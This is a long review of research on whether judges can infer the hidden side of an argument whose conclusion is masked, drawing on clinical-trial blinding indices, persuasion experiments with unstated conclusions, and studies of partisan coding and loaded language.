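The scratching study is unusual because the researchers randomly assigned women to guess either within two weeks of the procedure or at the end of three months, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Among early guessers, the Bang index was 0.60 for scratching and 0.19 for the placebo. Among late guessers, it was 0.41 and 0.27. The two groups' guesses did not differ significantly, and of 113 women who guessed at both times, 85 gave the same answer. This suggests that timing matters less than the dispute about it implies. But only 17 of the 136 late guessers had become pregnant, so few could base their guess on a striking outcome. The order of the questions could matter more for judges of a masked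 argument, because every judge has just formed an opinion of it.

Asking early also carries a risk. Lensen and colleagues warn that repeated questions may encourage participants to try to uncover their treatment, and Webster and colleagues say that asking at the wrong time can raise suspicion. The risk is probably greater for masked arguments, because patients in a trial generally know that there is a placebo, whereas a judge may not know that anyone has removed a conclusion. If a researcher asks whether the first argument about the hospital's scarce treatment favoured a lottery or waiting time, the judge learns that every argument has a hidden conclusion and what the options are, and may try to guess the conclusion of the next one.

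One precaution is to ask judges to guess the side only once, after their last rating. Another is to randomise the order, so that some judges guess before rating an argument and others rate it first. If supporters and opponents disagree more in the group that guessed first, the question has probably added bias. If they disagree equally in both groups, either the judges were inferring the side anyway or their inferences did not affect their ratings. Having a separate group guess avoids prompting the judges, but it shows only whether people can infer the side, not whether the judges did so while rating.

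"Don't know" should usually be an option. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) introduced an index that omits it, which makes the calculation easier but forces uncertain people to pick a side. One of the trials that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues re-analysed shows that the uncertainty can be real. Researchers testing a cholesterol drug then asked people who had said "don't know" to guess. Of the 246 who did, 124 were right, which is almost exactly half, whereas people who were merely reluctant to commit themselves would have done better.

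Confidence ratings help to separate judges who recognise an argument's side from those who guess it by luck, which a count of correct guesses can't do. Webster and colleagues would also ask people to explain their guess. "It talked about unrelieved pain" suggests leakage, while "it was a good argument" suggests that the judge rated the argument first and guessed its side from that rating.

The guessers should include committed partisans from both sides. Students with no interest in assisted dying could guess at near chance even though campaigners, the judges whose bias matters most, would recognise every argument. Researchers need both sides because partisans are also the people most likely to claim a good argument for their own side. Suppose 80% of supporters and 78% of opponents say that a masked argument is for legalisation. Since people with opposite loyalties agree, they must be relying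 on something in the text. If the figures are 80% and 40%, much of the supporters' success comes from their opinion of the argument. Even if partisans guessed at near chance, that would not prove that the text contains no clues, since classifiers have beaten human guessers in race-blind charging.

### Adjusting for correct guesses

If a mask has leaked, a researcher might try to estimate what the ratings would have been without the leak. The most developed attempt comes from research on psychedelic drugs, which are hard to test blind because people can often feel their effects. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* (2026) cites a review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials. Fewer than a third of the trials assessed blinding, and correct guesses about treatment were common.

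*Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues, 2021) studied 191 people who took very small doses of psychedelics at home. The participants hid the doses in opaque capsules, used empty capsules as placebos, and guessed which kind they had taken each time. *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed 233 observations from the study's first week, in which 72% of guesses were correct.

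Their method sorts the observations into four groups by what people took and what they guessed. It then draws at random from a statistical model of each group to build a new sample in which half guessed right and half guessed wrong, as would happen with perfect blinding. The researchers measured the drug's effect in this sample, repeated the process 100 times and averaged the results.

Before adjustment, the drug had statistically significant effects on five outcomes: energy, mood, creativity, emotional state and depression. Afterwards, only the effect on energy remained significant, and it fell from 11.5 points to 6.8. The effect on mood fell from 6.4 points to 2.7, and that on creativity from 6.4 to 2.0. The result for depression is less telling because the effect lost significance but barely changed in size, from 1.2 points to 1.1. Scores on computerised tests of thinking hardly changed,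 which makes sense if expectations mainly affect how people rate themselves.

The method also did well in simulated trials with a guess rate of 70%. When the drug did nothing and expectations produced the whole effect, ordinary analysis wrongly found a significant benefit in 78% of trials, compared with 3% after adjustment. When the drug had a true effect of 3 points and expectations added to it, ordinary analysis estimated the drug's effect at 5.69 points and the adjusted analysis at 3.04.

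These simulations assume that people guess from side effects and that their guesses then influence how they feel. If people instead guess from the benefit, the adjustment can remove a real effect. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge this but offer evidence that it was not the main problem in their trial. In that trial, 55% of participants said they had based their guesses mainly on bodily or perceptual sensations, and 23% said psychological benefits. The difference in mood between drug and placebo was also much smaller than people's ordinary day-to-day variation, so few could have noticed it. But the reasons participants gave were recollections of their own thinking, and Szigeti and colleagues accept that such recollections can't settle what caused the guesses.

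The adjustment can go badly wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose supporters of legalisation rate a batch of masked arguments in which the "for" arguments really are better. They give high ratings to 80% of the "for" arguments and 20% of the "against" ones. They can't recognise either side, so they guess that the arguments they rated highly are "for" and the rest are "against", and they are right 80% of the time.

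All the "for" arguments that the judges identified correctly have high ratings, and all the ones they got wrong have low ratings. If the researcher rebalances the data so that half of the guesses are correct, half of the "for" arguments and half of the "against" arguments have high ratings. This removes the real difference in quality, 60 percentage points, even though the guesses did not affect any ratings. Statisticians call this collider bias. It can arise when an analysis adjusts for something that both the treatment and the outcome influence, such as a guess made after rating.

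The same difficulty affects simpler comparisons between people who guessed right and people who guessed wrong. *Microdosing with psilocybin mushrooms*, a trial with 34 participants, found that the drug's immediate effects were significantly stronger than the placebo's only among those who correctly identified what they had taken. Recognising the drug may have intensified what they felt, or the stronger effects may have revealed what they had taken.

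The comparison is safer when the clue has nothing to do with the outcome. Webster and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin C for colds in which the vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet, a difference with no obvious connection to recovering from a cold. Vitamin C seemed to work in the trial as a whole, but not among participants who remained blinded. The comparison is less safe when a judge rates an argument, because the premises are both the main clue to the argument's side and what the judge is rating.

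Judges who guess correctly also aren't a random group, even if ratings have no influence on guesses. Judges who recognise an argument about assisted dying have probably followed the dispute more closely, and they may rate arguments differently for that reason alone. Szigeti and colleagues note that their rebalanced data no longer count as randomised, and that simple right-or-wrong guesses leave out how confident people were. To learn how much leakage changes ratings without relying on guesses, a researcher could randomly assign judges to see a masked argument with or without a label naming its side. If supporters and opponents disagree no more with the label than without it, the mask has removed no measurable bias.

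## Experiments that leave an argument's conclusion unstated

Since the 1950s, persuasion researchers have compared versions of a message with and without its conclusion. They wanted to learn whether a speaker persuades more people by stating a conclusion or by letting the audience reach it unaided, not to make anyone judge more fairly. The version without the conclusion closely resembles a masked argument, and a few researchers recorded what their audiences took it to mean.

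*Factors Affecting the Suasory Force of Implicit and Explicit Conclusions* (Cruz, 1991), a master's thesis that reviews six of these studies and adds another, describes the rival predictions. The psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought that people change only when they discover things for themselves, which favours leaving the conclusion out. Reactance theory also favours leaving it out, because it holds that people resist opinions they feel pushed towards. Against this, the psychologists Hovland and Mandell argued that a speaker who withholds a conclusion may seem to have something to hide, and that some listeners will never work out what the conclusion was. Masked judging needs judges who, like those listeners, do not work out the missing conclusion.

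### Devaluation, Korea and a compact disc player

In 1952, Hovland and Mandell gave 235 college students a message about economics. It explained some general principles and described the poor state of American finances, from which a listener could deduce that the United States should devalue its currency. The speaker stated that conclusion at the end of one version and left it to the audience in the other. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, reports that more than twice as many listeners moved towards the speaker's view when the speaker stated the conclusion. Cruz puts the effect at a correlation of 0.24. But Hovland and Mandell did not report what those who heard the other version thought the speaker wanted, so these listeners may have missed the conclusion or reached it and found it unconvincing.

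In 1955, Thistlethwaite, de Haan and Kamenetzky tested whether 428 Air Force recruits understood the conclusion of a message about the American policy of fighting a limited war in Korea. Recruits understood the conclusion better when the message stated it, so some of those who had to infer it must have missed it. Yet the two groups agreed with the message about equally (a correlation of 0.01). Of the six studies in the thesis, only this one reported whether people could state the conclusion.

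Stating the conclusion mattered for devaluation but not for Korea. Cohen reports one suggested reason, that newspapers had already explained the arguments about Korea in terms anyone could follow, while few people understood devaluation. If this is right, prior knowledge and an easy subject both help an audience infer an unstated conclusion. The arguments about assisted dying and the hospital tie differ in the same way. The devaluation and Korea studies can't establish this explanation, though, because they differ in their audiences, messages and measures.

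The third study, by Kardes in 1988, is the best known for examining what readers do unprompted. Its 192 participants read an advertisement for a compact disc player that either stated certain conclusions or omitted them. To raise involvement (how much the subject mattered to the reader), some copies included a warning that readers would probably own a player sooner than they thought and that some players were very bad. Involved readers liked the product about equally whether the conclusions were stated (5.54) or omitted (5.65). Uninvolved readers liked it a little less when they were omitted (4.88, compared with 5.21). Kardes inferred that involved readers had drawn the missing conclusions themselves.

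The attitude scores support this only weakly. When Cruz rebuilt the full analysis from the published averages, involvement raised liking overall, but its interaction with missing conclusions was not statistically significant. The response times are more interesting. Uninvolved readers who had seen no conclusions took longest to answer questions about them, as one would expect if they drew the conclusions only when asked. Kardes did not report whether the answers were right. According to *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010), O'Keefe does not count this as a study of missing conclusions, because what varied was the detail of the supporting arguments. Every reader of an advertisement knows that the overall conclusion is to buy the product.

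### How much readers recover

Cruz complains that earlier researchers described their messages too vaguely for readers to tell whether they were properly implicit. Those researchers deleted the final conclusion but may have left other conclusions in the text. Cruz's thesis therefore prints its messages in full. One argues for legalising marijuana, which makes this experiment the closest of the group to masking a moral argument.

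One of the message's three arguments starts from the premises that Americans value their freedom, that alcohol and tobacco are legal although dangerous, and that other substances are illegal although less dangerous. It then names marijuana as one such substance and concludes that its use should be legal too. A moderately implicit version omits the conclusion but still names marijuana. A strongly implicit version omits both, so the reader learns only that some less dangerous substances are illegal. Each of the 176 undergraduate participants read one version of this message and one version of another, which argued that a university should replace its three-term "quarter" calendar with semesters.

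Afterwards, they answered true-or-false questions about the writer's opinion and main point. Some questions proved unreliable, leaving three usable ones about marijuana and four about semesters. The thesis does not list the average score for each version, but its regression results imply the following scores for a reader of average involvement:

| Version | Marijuana: correct answers | Semesters: correct answers |
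|---|---|---|
| Conclusion stated | 85% | 92% |
| Conclusion deleted | 68% | 87% |
| Conclusion and topic deleted | 42% | 80% |

Guessing would score 50%. Readers without the conclusion beat that score by about half as much as other readers did on the marijuana message, and by nearly nine tenths as much on the semesters message. An ordinary mask, which deletes only the conclusion, therefore leaked a good deal of it in the first case and almost all of it in the second. Cruz suggests that students knew more about the calendar dispute, which affected their own university.

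Deleting the topic did hide the conclusion about marijuana, but the low score overstates how well it was hidden. One of the three questions asked whether the message was mainly about marijuana, and someone who had read a text that never mentioned it had good reason to say no. The deletion also keeps judges from evaluating the argument properly, since they cannot check whether a substance is less dangerous than alcohol without knowing which substance it is.

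These scores are not guess rates, and two features of the experiment probably inflate them. Between reading the message and taking the test, participants answered six questions about their own views on marijuana, and some must have learned from these what the message was about. Also, nobody read a message against legalisation, so a student who assumed that any editorial about marijuana argues for legalising it would have been right every time. A proper test would have needed a side-swapped pair of messages, one for legalisation and one against.

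Participants also placed the writer on the attitude scale they had used for themselves. Students who favoured legalisation placed the writer further towards legalisation than opponents did (a correlation of 0.23), while views on semesters made almost no difference (−0.04). Supporters may have recognised their own arguments, or they may have projected their views by assuming that a sensible writer would agree with them. Again, only a message for the other side could separate the two explanations. If supporters had also placed an opposing writer too close to themselves, that would have pointed to projection.

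Involvement had no detectable effect on how well students understood either message. The apparent conflict with Kardes may arise because Kardes timed people's answers, while Cruz counted correct ones. Involvement could easily make people more likely to draw a conclusion unprompted without making them better at finding it when asked. But the thesis is only a weak test, because its attempt to manipulate involvement mostly failed and the analysis had to rely on how involved students said they were.

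If Kardes was right about involvement, judges with a stake in a hidden conclusion are the most likely to infer it spontaneously. A guess rate can't distinguish spontaneous inference from inference made only when asked, because it counts both. Response times might, at least for the first question, because a judge who has already worked out the side should answer quickly.

### The small advantage of stating a conclusion

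Cruz combined the six early studies, with 1,423 participants, and found that messages with a stated conclusion were slightly more persuasive (a correlation of 0.08). O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) later found an average correlation of 0.10 across 17 studies with 3,110 participants, in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. If half of an audience were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that about 55% were persuaded with the conclusion stated and 45% without it.

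The average effect is fairly certain to be above zero (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), but the results vary a lot between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculate a prediction interval, the range where the result of the next similar study should fall, of −0.19 to 0.37. Stating the conclusion could therefore make the next message a good deal more persuasive or somewhat less persuasive.

The obvious explanation for the advantage is that some people miss an unstated conclusion. The thesis tested a chain in which stating the conclusion improves understanding, better understanding makes the writer seem more committed, and a writer who seems more committed changes more minds. The marijuana data fitted this chain, but the last link was weak. Multiplying the three links gives a correlation of only about 0.04 between stating the conclusion and changing attitudes, and close to zero for semesters.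 The measure of attitude change was unreliable, which would shrink the result, and so many students placed the semester writer at the top of the scale that their ratings varied too little to explain much.

Advertising also fits the explanation. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* describes an experiment by Sawyer and Howard in which advertisements persuaded better without a stated conclusion. Cruz pointed out in a later review that these texts were short and that "buy the product" is hard to miss. Stating a conclusion that nobody can miss should not make an advertisement more persuasive.

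Other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that stating a conclusion persuades people only because they would otherwise miss it. Thistlethwaite and colleagues improved their recruits' understanding without changing their opinions. The idea also implies that stating conclusions should help most with audiences who are least able to work them out, but reviewers disagree about whether the early studies found this. Cohen reports that stated conclusions had more effect on the less intelligent recruits, whereas Cruz writes that neither Thistlethwaite and colleagues nor Hovland and Mandell reported such a difference. O'Keefe notes that the usual view in general accounts of the field is that intelligent audiences can manage without a stated conclusion, but that these accounts typically rely on two or three studies. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002)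 reports that in the full set of 17 studies, the advantage of stating the conclusion appeared to be the same for more and less educated audiences.

Some readers probably miss unstated conclusions, but we can't work out how many from the size of the persuasive advantage of stating them. Suppose that a message persuades 60% of people who grasp its conclusion and 40% of those who don't. If everyone grasps a stated conclusion and half grasp an unstated one, deleting it lowers persuasion by 10 percentage points. If the message instead persuaded 80% of those who grasp the conclusion, and still 40% of those who don't, the same 10-point drop would mean that only a quarter missed it. Measuring how often readers infer a hidden conclusion requires asking them what they inferred, which most of these researchers did not do.

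### Opponents were no easier to persuade

The persuasion experiments provide a rough test of the reasoning behind masking. If people resist an argument because they see a conclusion they dislike, they should be more receptive when the conclusion is hidden. Weiss and Steenbock predicted this in 1965, based on Rogers's ideas about therapy.

Contrary to that prediction, hiding the conclusion never made opponents easier to persuade in the three early studies that compared people by their initial opinion. Among recruits who initially opposed the policy in Korea, the average attitude was 2.91 after a message that stated its conclusion and 2.82 after one that did not, with higher scores meaning more favourable. A study by Fine found no difference among opponents either. Weiss and Steenbock found that opponents were *more* persuaded when the conclusion was stated. The review of 17 studies also found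 no sign that the effect of stating a conclusion depended on the audience's starting position.

This should lower expectations for masked judging a little. The opponents may have inferred the unstated conclusion, or they may have disliked the premises themselves. Either would also be a problem for a masked judge. But the experiments measured whether people changed their minds, and an opponent can find an argument stronger without changing sides. In the marijuana experiment, attitudes moved by an average of 0.7 points on a scale from 6 to 42, and students' views before and after reading correlated at 0.94. A measure that hardly changes for any version of a message is poor at detecting bias. Ratings of quality, as in the belief-bias experiments, are much more sensitive.

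Researchers have studied an audience's stake in the issue even less than its initial opinion. In 1968, Tubbs compared more and less committed audiences and reported that commitment changed the effect of stating a conclusion. That result disappeared when Cruz redid the faulty analysis. The study had 52 participants, with only six highly committed people reading each version, so it was too small to rule out a large difference.

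### Inferring a claim and accepting it

Thistlethwaite and colleagues' recruits show that people can understand a conclusion without being persuaded by it. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap more closely, using single sentences instead of whole arguments. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" literally means that the two are equal, but it treats boys as the standard, so a reader may infer that boys are naturally better. The paper studied this inference in two preregistered experiments with 1,593 American adults.

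In the first experiment, 597 people read a short report that boys and girls perform equally well in mathematics. Half read sentences that named girls first, and half read sentences that named boys first. Everyone then had to choose which sex is naturally more skilled. A separate task measured whether participants could draw the inference when asked. They read about a journalist who privately believed a stereotype about two invented peoples, then worked out which wording the journalist would choose or which of the two peoples the journalist thought better. They got 76% of these questions right, where guessing would give 50%.

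People who were better at drawing the inference were also more likely to accept it in their own judgement about mathematics, but many resisted it. Holmes and colleagues asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most, and 71% pointed to the sentences about equality. Putting girls first raised the share who chose boys from 29% to 51% in this group, and from 35% to 77% among everyone else. The two groups were equally good at drawing the inference, so a failure to draw it doesn't explain the smaller rise in the first group. The researchers conclude that people in that group noticed an implied stereotype and discounted it.

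When the sentences compared children from Montana and Wyoming, whom a separate sample had rated about equal at mathematics, people had no reason to resist the implication. They chose Montana 65% of the time if the wording favored Montana and 43% if it favored Wyoming, and those who pointed to the crucial sentences were now swayed about as much as the others. The evidence for discounting is indirect, as Holmes and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on explanations people gave afterward and on comparisons between experiments.

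Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy hard thinking, did not predict whether people accepted the implied claim in either experiment, once the researchers had controlled for skill at drawing the inference and for other abilities. This result leaves open whether people who enjoy thinking are quicker to notice a hidden conclusion.

In masked judging, a judge who resists the inferred conclusion may show belief bias, although nobody in these experiments rated an argument. Accepting the conclusion could also bias a judge, though less obviously. Suppose a judge with no view on the hospital tie reads a masked argument for a lottery, infers the conclusion and finds it reasonable. The judge now mildly prefers a lottery, and the next argument, for waiting time, goes against that preference. Shuffling the order of the arguments for each judge would stop this from favouring one side overall.

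In an earlier study by Chestnut and Markman, participants were swayed by the same kind of sentence about girls and boys, but rated the sentences as fairly egalitarian when asked directly. Holmes and colleagues take this to suggest that people had absorbed an implication without being aware of it. If judges can do the same with a masked argument, some will be biased by a conclusion they cannot name, and guess rates will make the mask look more effective than it is.

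### From audiences to judges

The experiments that deleted whole conclusions used materials most like those in masked judging, and the marijuana message could be used in a masking study almost unchanged. These experiments also have an advantage over most tests of masking, because their audiences didn't know anything was missing. A judge told to rate an argument with its conclusion removed is likely to wonder what the conclusion was, and may well infer it more often than these audiences did.

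Partisans would probably infer an unstated conclusion more often than the participants in the six early studies did, because they know the arguments better. Five of those studies used undergraduates and the other used recruits, and many of the participants had no side to defend on the topics they were given, such as devaluation or compact disc players. Hovland and Mandell's result in particular is not good evidence that masking would work for arguments about abortion.

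At least three of the early studies used two-sided messages, which mention opposing arguments as well as supporting ones. Stating the conclusion made more difference in these three (a correlation of 0.11) than in the others (0.06), though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Cruz suggests that an audience needs more help when a text presents conflicting views. If the difference is real, judges will find it harder to tell which side an argument supports when it deals fairly with objections, and they would be most biased against arguments that ignore the other side.

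## Experiments on reading a side into masked or ambiguous statements

Political scientists often pay people, called coders or annotators, to read a party's statements and record the position each one takes on an issue. Coders who see the party's name may record what they already believe about the party instead of the position in the text, so some researchers have tried hiding the name. A coder reading an unnamed party's statement has almost the same task as a masked judge guessing the hidden side. However, most of these experiments used single sentences or headlines, not arguments with a deleted conclusion, and usually hid the speaker.

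### A party called X

In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Each participant read a sentence on each of four issues. Some participants saw the name of a party and others saw "X". Independently of that, some read sentences that stated which way policy should go, and others read sentences that left the direction out. The American sentences were:

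| Party (or X) | Direction stated | Direction left out |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Immigration should be made more difficult | Many immigrants are crossing our borders |
| Democrats | We need to put a tax on carbon emissions | Carbon emissions policy should be implemented differently |
| Democrats | We should implement a wealth tax for the richest Americans | The tax system should be implemented differently |
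| Republicans | The U.S. needs to consider military build-up in the Pacific Ocean | There should be a different military presence in the Pacific Ocean |

Participants then gave the party's position as in favour, against, no stance or don't know.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Under strict scoring, a sentence takes a stance only if it contains both a change and a direction, so the right answer for everything in the last column is "no stance". Under lenient scoring, which they added after registering their plan, either "in favour" or "against" is right for the last three sentences in that column. They allowed this because ordinary readers fill gaps with what they know, and someone studying how news affects its audience wants to record what readers take from a text.

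Nearly everyone correctly read the sentences that stated a direction. When the direction was missing, most people supplied a stance anyway. In an exploratory analysis, 85% did so when the party's name was shown and 80% when it was replaced with "X", a difference of only five points. Masking seems to help more on another measure from the same analysis, in which omitting the direction lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points with the name and 30 with "X". But this measure must count some of the supplied stances as correct, because accuracy would have fallen by much more than 45 points if they had all been scored as wrong.

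The 80% figure is partly due to the wording of the sentences, so it is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems. Someone who thinks that the tax system "should be implemented differently" is presumably unhappy with it now. Most readers answered "against" to nearly all of the sentences without a direction, and they may have meant only that X was against current policy. That sensible reading leaves open whether X wants the rich to pay more or less, which is the direction a mask is supposed to hide in masked judging. The 80% also doesn't show how often readers guessed that direction correctly, because strict scoring marks both directions wrong and lenient scoring accepts both.

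The immigration sentence is the most like a premise, because it states a fact without calling for change. It was also the only one that readers mostly took to be neutral when they didn't know the party. When the party was named, most readers found a stance. This suggests that a single factual premise may reveal little about a stance until the reader knows who is speaking. However, when van der Velden and colleagues analysed each issue separately, they reported that masking made people more likely to read a stance into the immigration sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Either way, a complete argument is harder to mask than a single premise, because readers can interpret each premise in light of the others.

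The researchers expected readers who were ideologically far from a party to misread it more often, but overall they did not. For the sentences without a direction, distance had small effects that varied with the country and the scoring. Under strict scoring, Dutch readers far from the party were about ten points *less* likely to be wrong than readers close to it. Under lenient scoring, American readers' accuracy fell by about five points with distance. Readers with more political knowledge were right more often in the Netherlands but less often in the United States. Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that knowledgeable readers are more likely to pick up a position that nobody has stated, but their tests of that hypothesis mostly did not support it.

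Ideology had little influence to begin with and, unsurprisingly, masking did not reduce it in either country. Masking changed the influence of knowledge only in the Netherlands, and only under lenient scoring. Neutral testers may therefore be reasonable stand-ins for partisans when the statements are plain sentences about policy. But participants only had to report a party's position, not judge how good the statement was, and a partisan who reads a sentence accurately can still mark it unfairly.

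### What a party label adds

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, randomly assigned party labels to statements on immigration from election manifestos, leaving some unlabelled. Ten coders each read 200 statements. They were more likely to code a statement as pro-immigration if it was labelled as coming from the Greens. Labels naming mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. Others have since repeated the experiment with language models.

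The populist radical right's label also affected coders' choices, but accounts conflict on the direction. According to the paper's abstract, coders were less likely to choose the anti-immigration category when they saw that label. Van der Velden and colleagues cite the experiment as showing the opposite, more intuitive result, that coders read the same sentence as more hostile to immigration when it seemed to come from the radical right. If the abstract is correct, coders may have expected harsher language from the party and found an ordinary manifesto sentence mild by comparison.

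Coders seemed to rely on labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous. Masked judges who suspect they know the writer probably do the same, relying on their guess mainly when the premises could support either side.

Hayes, Lee and Wood (2018), in *Ideological group influence*, examined how readers judge a statement once they have settled on its meaning. In their first experiment, 381 students read a statement hardly anyone could object to, that improving public education requires the government to address the problem of children who are struggling academically. Students who thought a Republican had said it found it more conservative than average, and those who thought a Democrat had said it found it more liberal. Liberal students then rated the statement higher the more liberal it seemed to them, and conservatives did the reverse. Students who identified with neither side showed no clear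 effect, as one would expect if the bias depends on having a stake.

The second experiment, with 600 American adults, used statements such as one about the need to develop "our own energy resources". Participants chose whether this meant renewable energy or more oil exploration. Both the senator's party and the participants' own politics influenced the choice, and conservatives were more likely to choose the conservative meaning. Cruz's students who favoured legalising marijuana may have done something similar when they placed the writer closer to their own view.

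Participants who had seen a senator's name then reconsidered the statement. Some imagined that the same senator had meant the opposite, and their agreement rose when the new meaning suited their politics and fell when it did not. Others imagined that a senator from the rival party had said the same thing with the same meaning, and their agreement hardly changed. So people were reacting to the side they had inferred, not to the name. Hiding a writer's identity would do little to prevent bias in a judge who can work out the side from the text.

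However, these changes were imagined, and people may be reluctant to admit that a party label sways them. *Party over policy* (2003) describes four studies in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on their party's position. The participants denied that their party had influenced them, but thought it would influence others, especially their opponents. So if a judge says that knowing the side made no difference, that is weak evidence that it didn't.

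Hayes and colleagues also mention pilot data in which people inferred the same ideological meanings while a second task occupied their attention. If that result holds up, a tired judge grading many arguments could still infer a side. The pilot doesn't show whether the judge would do so unprompted, since participants still had to say what the statements meant.

*The partisan penalty* reports the studies closest to the ratings in masked judging. Across four studies, 4,406 people rated the quality of reasons for and against political positions. In the fourth study, the same reason got a lower rating under the other party's label than under the participant's own, and swapping the labels reversed the ratings. More troubling for masking, participants in the first three studies marked down reasons from the other party's supporters even when those supporters shared the participants' stance. A Democrat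 and a Republican who both oppose a law may do so for different reasons, and each may think the other's reasons are poor. If the content of the reasons causes this penalty, hiding the conclusion can't remove it, because the two people already agree on the conclusion.

### Loaded words and unsigned statements

Most masked arguments have no party label, so judges who want to know the writer's politics have to rely on the wording. In *Partisan language in a polarized world*, Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested how partisans react to wording alone in two experiments with 1,121 Americans. In the first, Democrats and Republicans read invented speakers' descriptions of political events. One speaker might describe a change to election law as a move to "expand voting rights", another as a move to "reduce election security", and a neutral speaker might say that it relaxed identification rules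 and expanded postal voting. The researchers also gave participants a detailed factual account of each event and told them to treat it as accurate.

Participants all had the same facts, but a speaker's wording affected what they thought of the speaker. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, reports that partisans found speakers who used their own side's language more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than neutral speakers, and speakers who used the other side's language less so. Participants also guessed each speaker's party. The more strongly they placed a speaker in their own party, the better they rated that speaker, according to *More biased = more trustworthy?* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the research.

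This is close to a complete case of harmful leakage. The speaker's allegiance was hidden, a few words revealed it, and ratings shifted accordingly. But people rated the speaker rather than an argument, and the question about party may have encouraged them to think in those terms.

In the second experiment, participants said how far they agreed with the actions described. Loaded wording pushed their opinions further towards their own side, especially when they knew little else about the event. More detail weakened the effect but didn't remove it. This is a reason to give masked judges specific premises, such as the share of dying patients whose pain resists treatment, rather than short, emotive ones. It is also a reason to edit the premises into neutral wording. Dolan reports that neutral wording was the best way to win trust from both Democrats and Republicans, who agreed that the neutral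 descriptions were accurate.

Partisans can also infer a writer's allegiance from clues that carry almost no information. *To laugh or to cry* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo, 2018) gave people pairs of words such as "useful" and "useless" and asked which one a member of a particular party was more likely to say. Democrats credited their own side with the positive word, or the other side with the negative one, in 71% of their answers, and Republicans did the same in 66% of theirs. Yet in the records of Congress, the two parties' speech is almost equally positive, differing by about 0.03 standard deviations.

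A second study asked about single words, on a scale from 1 (almost certainly a Democrat) to 6 (almost certainly a Republican). Democrats rated "accurate" 2.76 on average and Republicans rated it 4.70, so each group thought the word sounded like its own side. The pattern reversed for "blame", which Democrats rated 4.52 and Republicans 2.78. Only 33 Republicans took part in the first study and 46 in the second, but the same tendency makes judges attribute good arguments to their own side.

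When partisans guess this way, they will be confident and often wrong. Suppose a supporter of legalising assisted dying reads a warmly worded argument *against* it, about caring for frail patients, and assumes that an ally wrote it. The supporter then rates the argument more highly, so masking has accidentally favoured the other side. Such mistakes reduce the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial arguments, but they add noise to individual ratings.

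A reader's party also seems to be an unreliable guide to how they will interpret a text. Palmieri (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Readers' Intuition of the Political Stances*, asked American voters to annotate news headlines without showing them the source. The voters' interpretations did not always match the party they identified with.

### When testers miss a side in plain view

*Differential Bias* (Palomino, Potthast and colleagues, 2022) used real arguments of two or three sentences from a debating website. In the study, 571 online workers compared two texts on the same topic, each made up of four arguments, and decided which was more one-sided or whether they were equally so. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

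One group of workers started with no help and got 38% right, barely better than guessing. Another group got 58% right after first reading an explanation of balance and labelling individual arguments as for or against, and only later making the comparison without help. Training was probably not the only cause of the difference, because the second group also had to pass a test before starting, which would have screened out careless workers. Some workers had misunderstood what they were looking for, and explained their choices by emotional tone or a lack of facts instead of the balance between the two sides.

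The labelling task is more useful for judging masks, because it resembles asking people to guess an argument's side. After the researchers excluded workers who answered "neutral" or "unknown", the rest labelled arguments correctly about 62% of the time. This is surprisingly low, given that nobody had removed any conclusions. One argument even includes the statement that a woman can decide to have an abortion. Haigh and colleagues' readers never saw the conclusion, but when they named a side, they were right more than 99% of the time.

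The difference may arise because slippery-slope arguments are unusually easy to place, because some online workers pay little attention, or because "for" is an unclear label on a topic such as capitalism versus socialism. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used these workers to test a mask could have concluded that it worked even if it hid nothing.

Testers should therefore guess the side of some complete arguments as well as masked ones. Suppose they identify 62% of the complete arguments and 58% of the masked ones. They beat chance by 12 points with the conclusion visible and by 8 points with it hidden, so they kept two thirds of their advantage over chance. Palomino and colleagues also found that workers who were good at labelling single arguments were much better at comparing whole texts (59% correct against 31% in the group without training), while education made no difference. A short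 labelling test would therefore be a better way to choose testers than asking for a degree.

### Language that only some readers decode

Even careful testers can miss a clue meant for another audience. A dog whistle, for example, is a phrase with an extra meaning that one audience recognises and others overlook. A political psychologist writing in The Conversation cites George W. Bush's 2003 reference to the American people's "wonder-working power". Most listeners probably heard only a nice turn of phrase, but many Pentecostals knew it from a hymn.

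The psychologist tested the phrase in a speech by a fictional candidate. Pentecostals who heard it had a better first impression of the candidate than those who heard a version with no religious language (3.94 compared with 3.47 on a five-point scale). Among other Americans who did not recognise the phrase, it made almost no difference (3.61 and 3.66). If those Americans had been checking whether a masked text still revealed its side, they would have had no reason to flag the phrase.

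In four experiments with 4,307 American Christians, Al-Kire, Miller and colleagues (*White by Another Name?*) found a similar split over a whole topic, the claim that society is biased against Christians. White Christians thought that a politician who worried about this bias would also be more willing to fight for White people, while Black Christians thought the same politician was unlikely to fight for Black people. Reading about anti-Christian bias also led White Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against White people. Averaging all the readers together would have hidden these differences.

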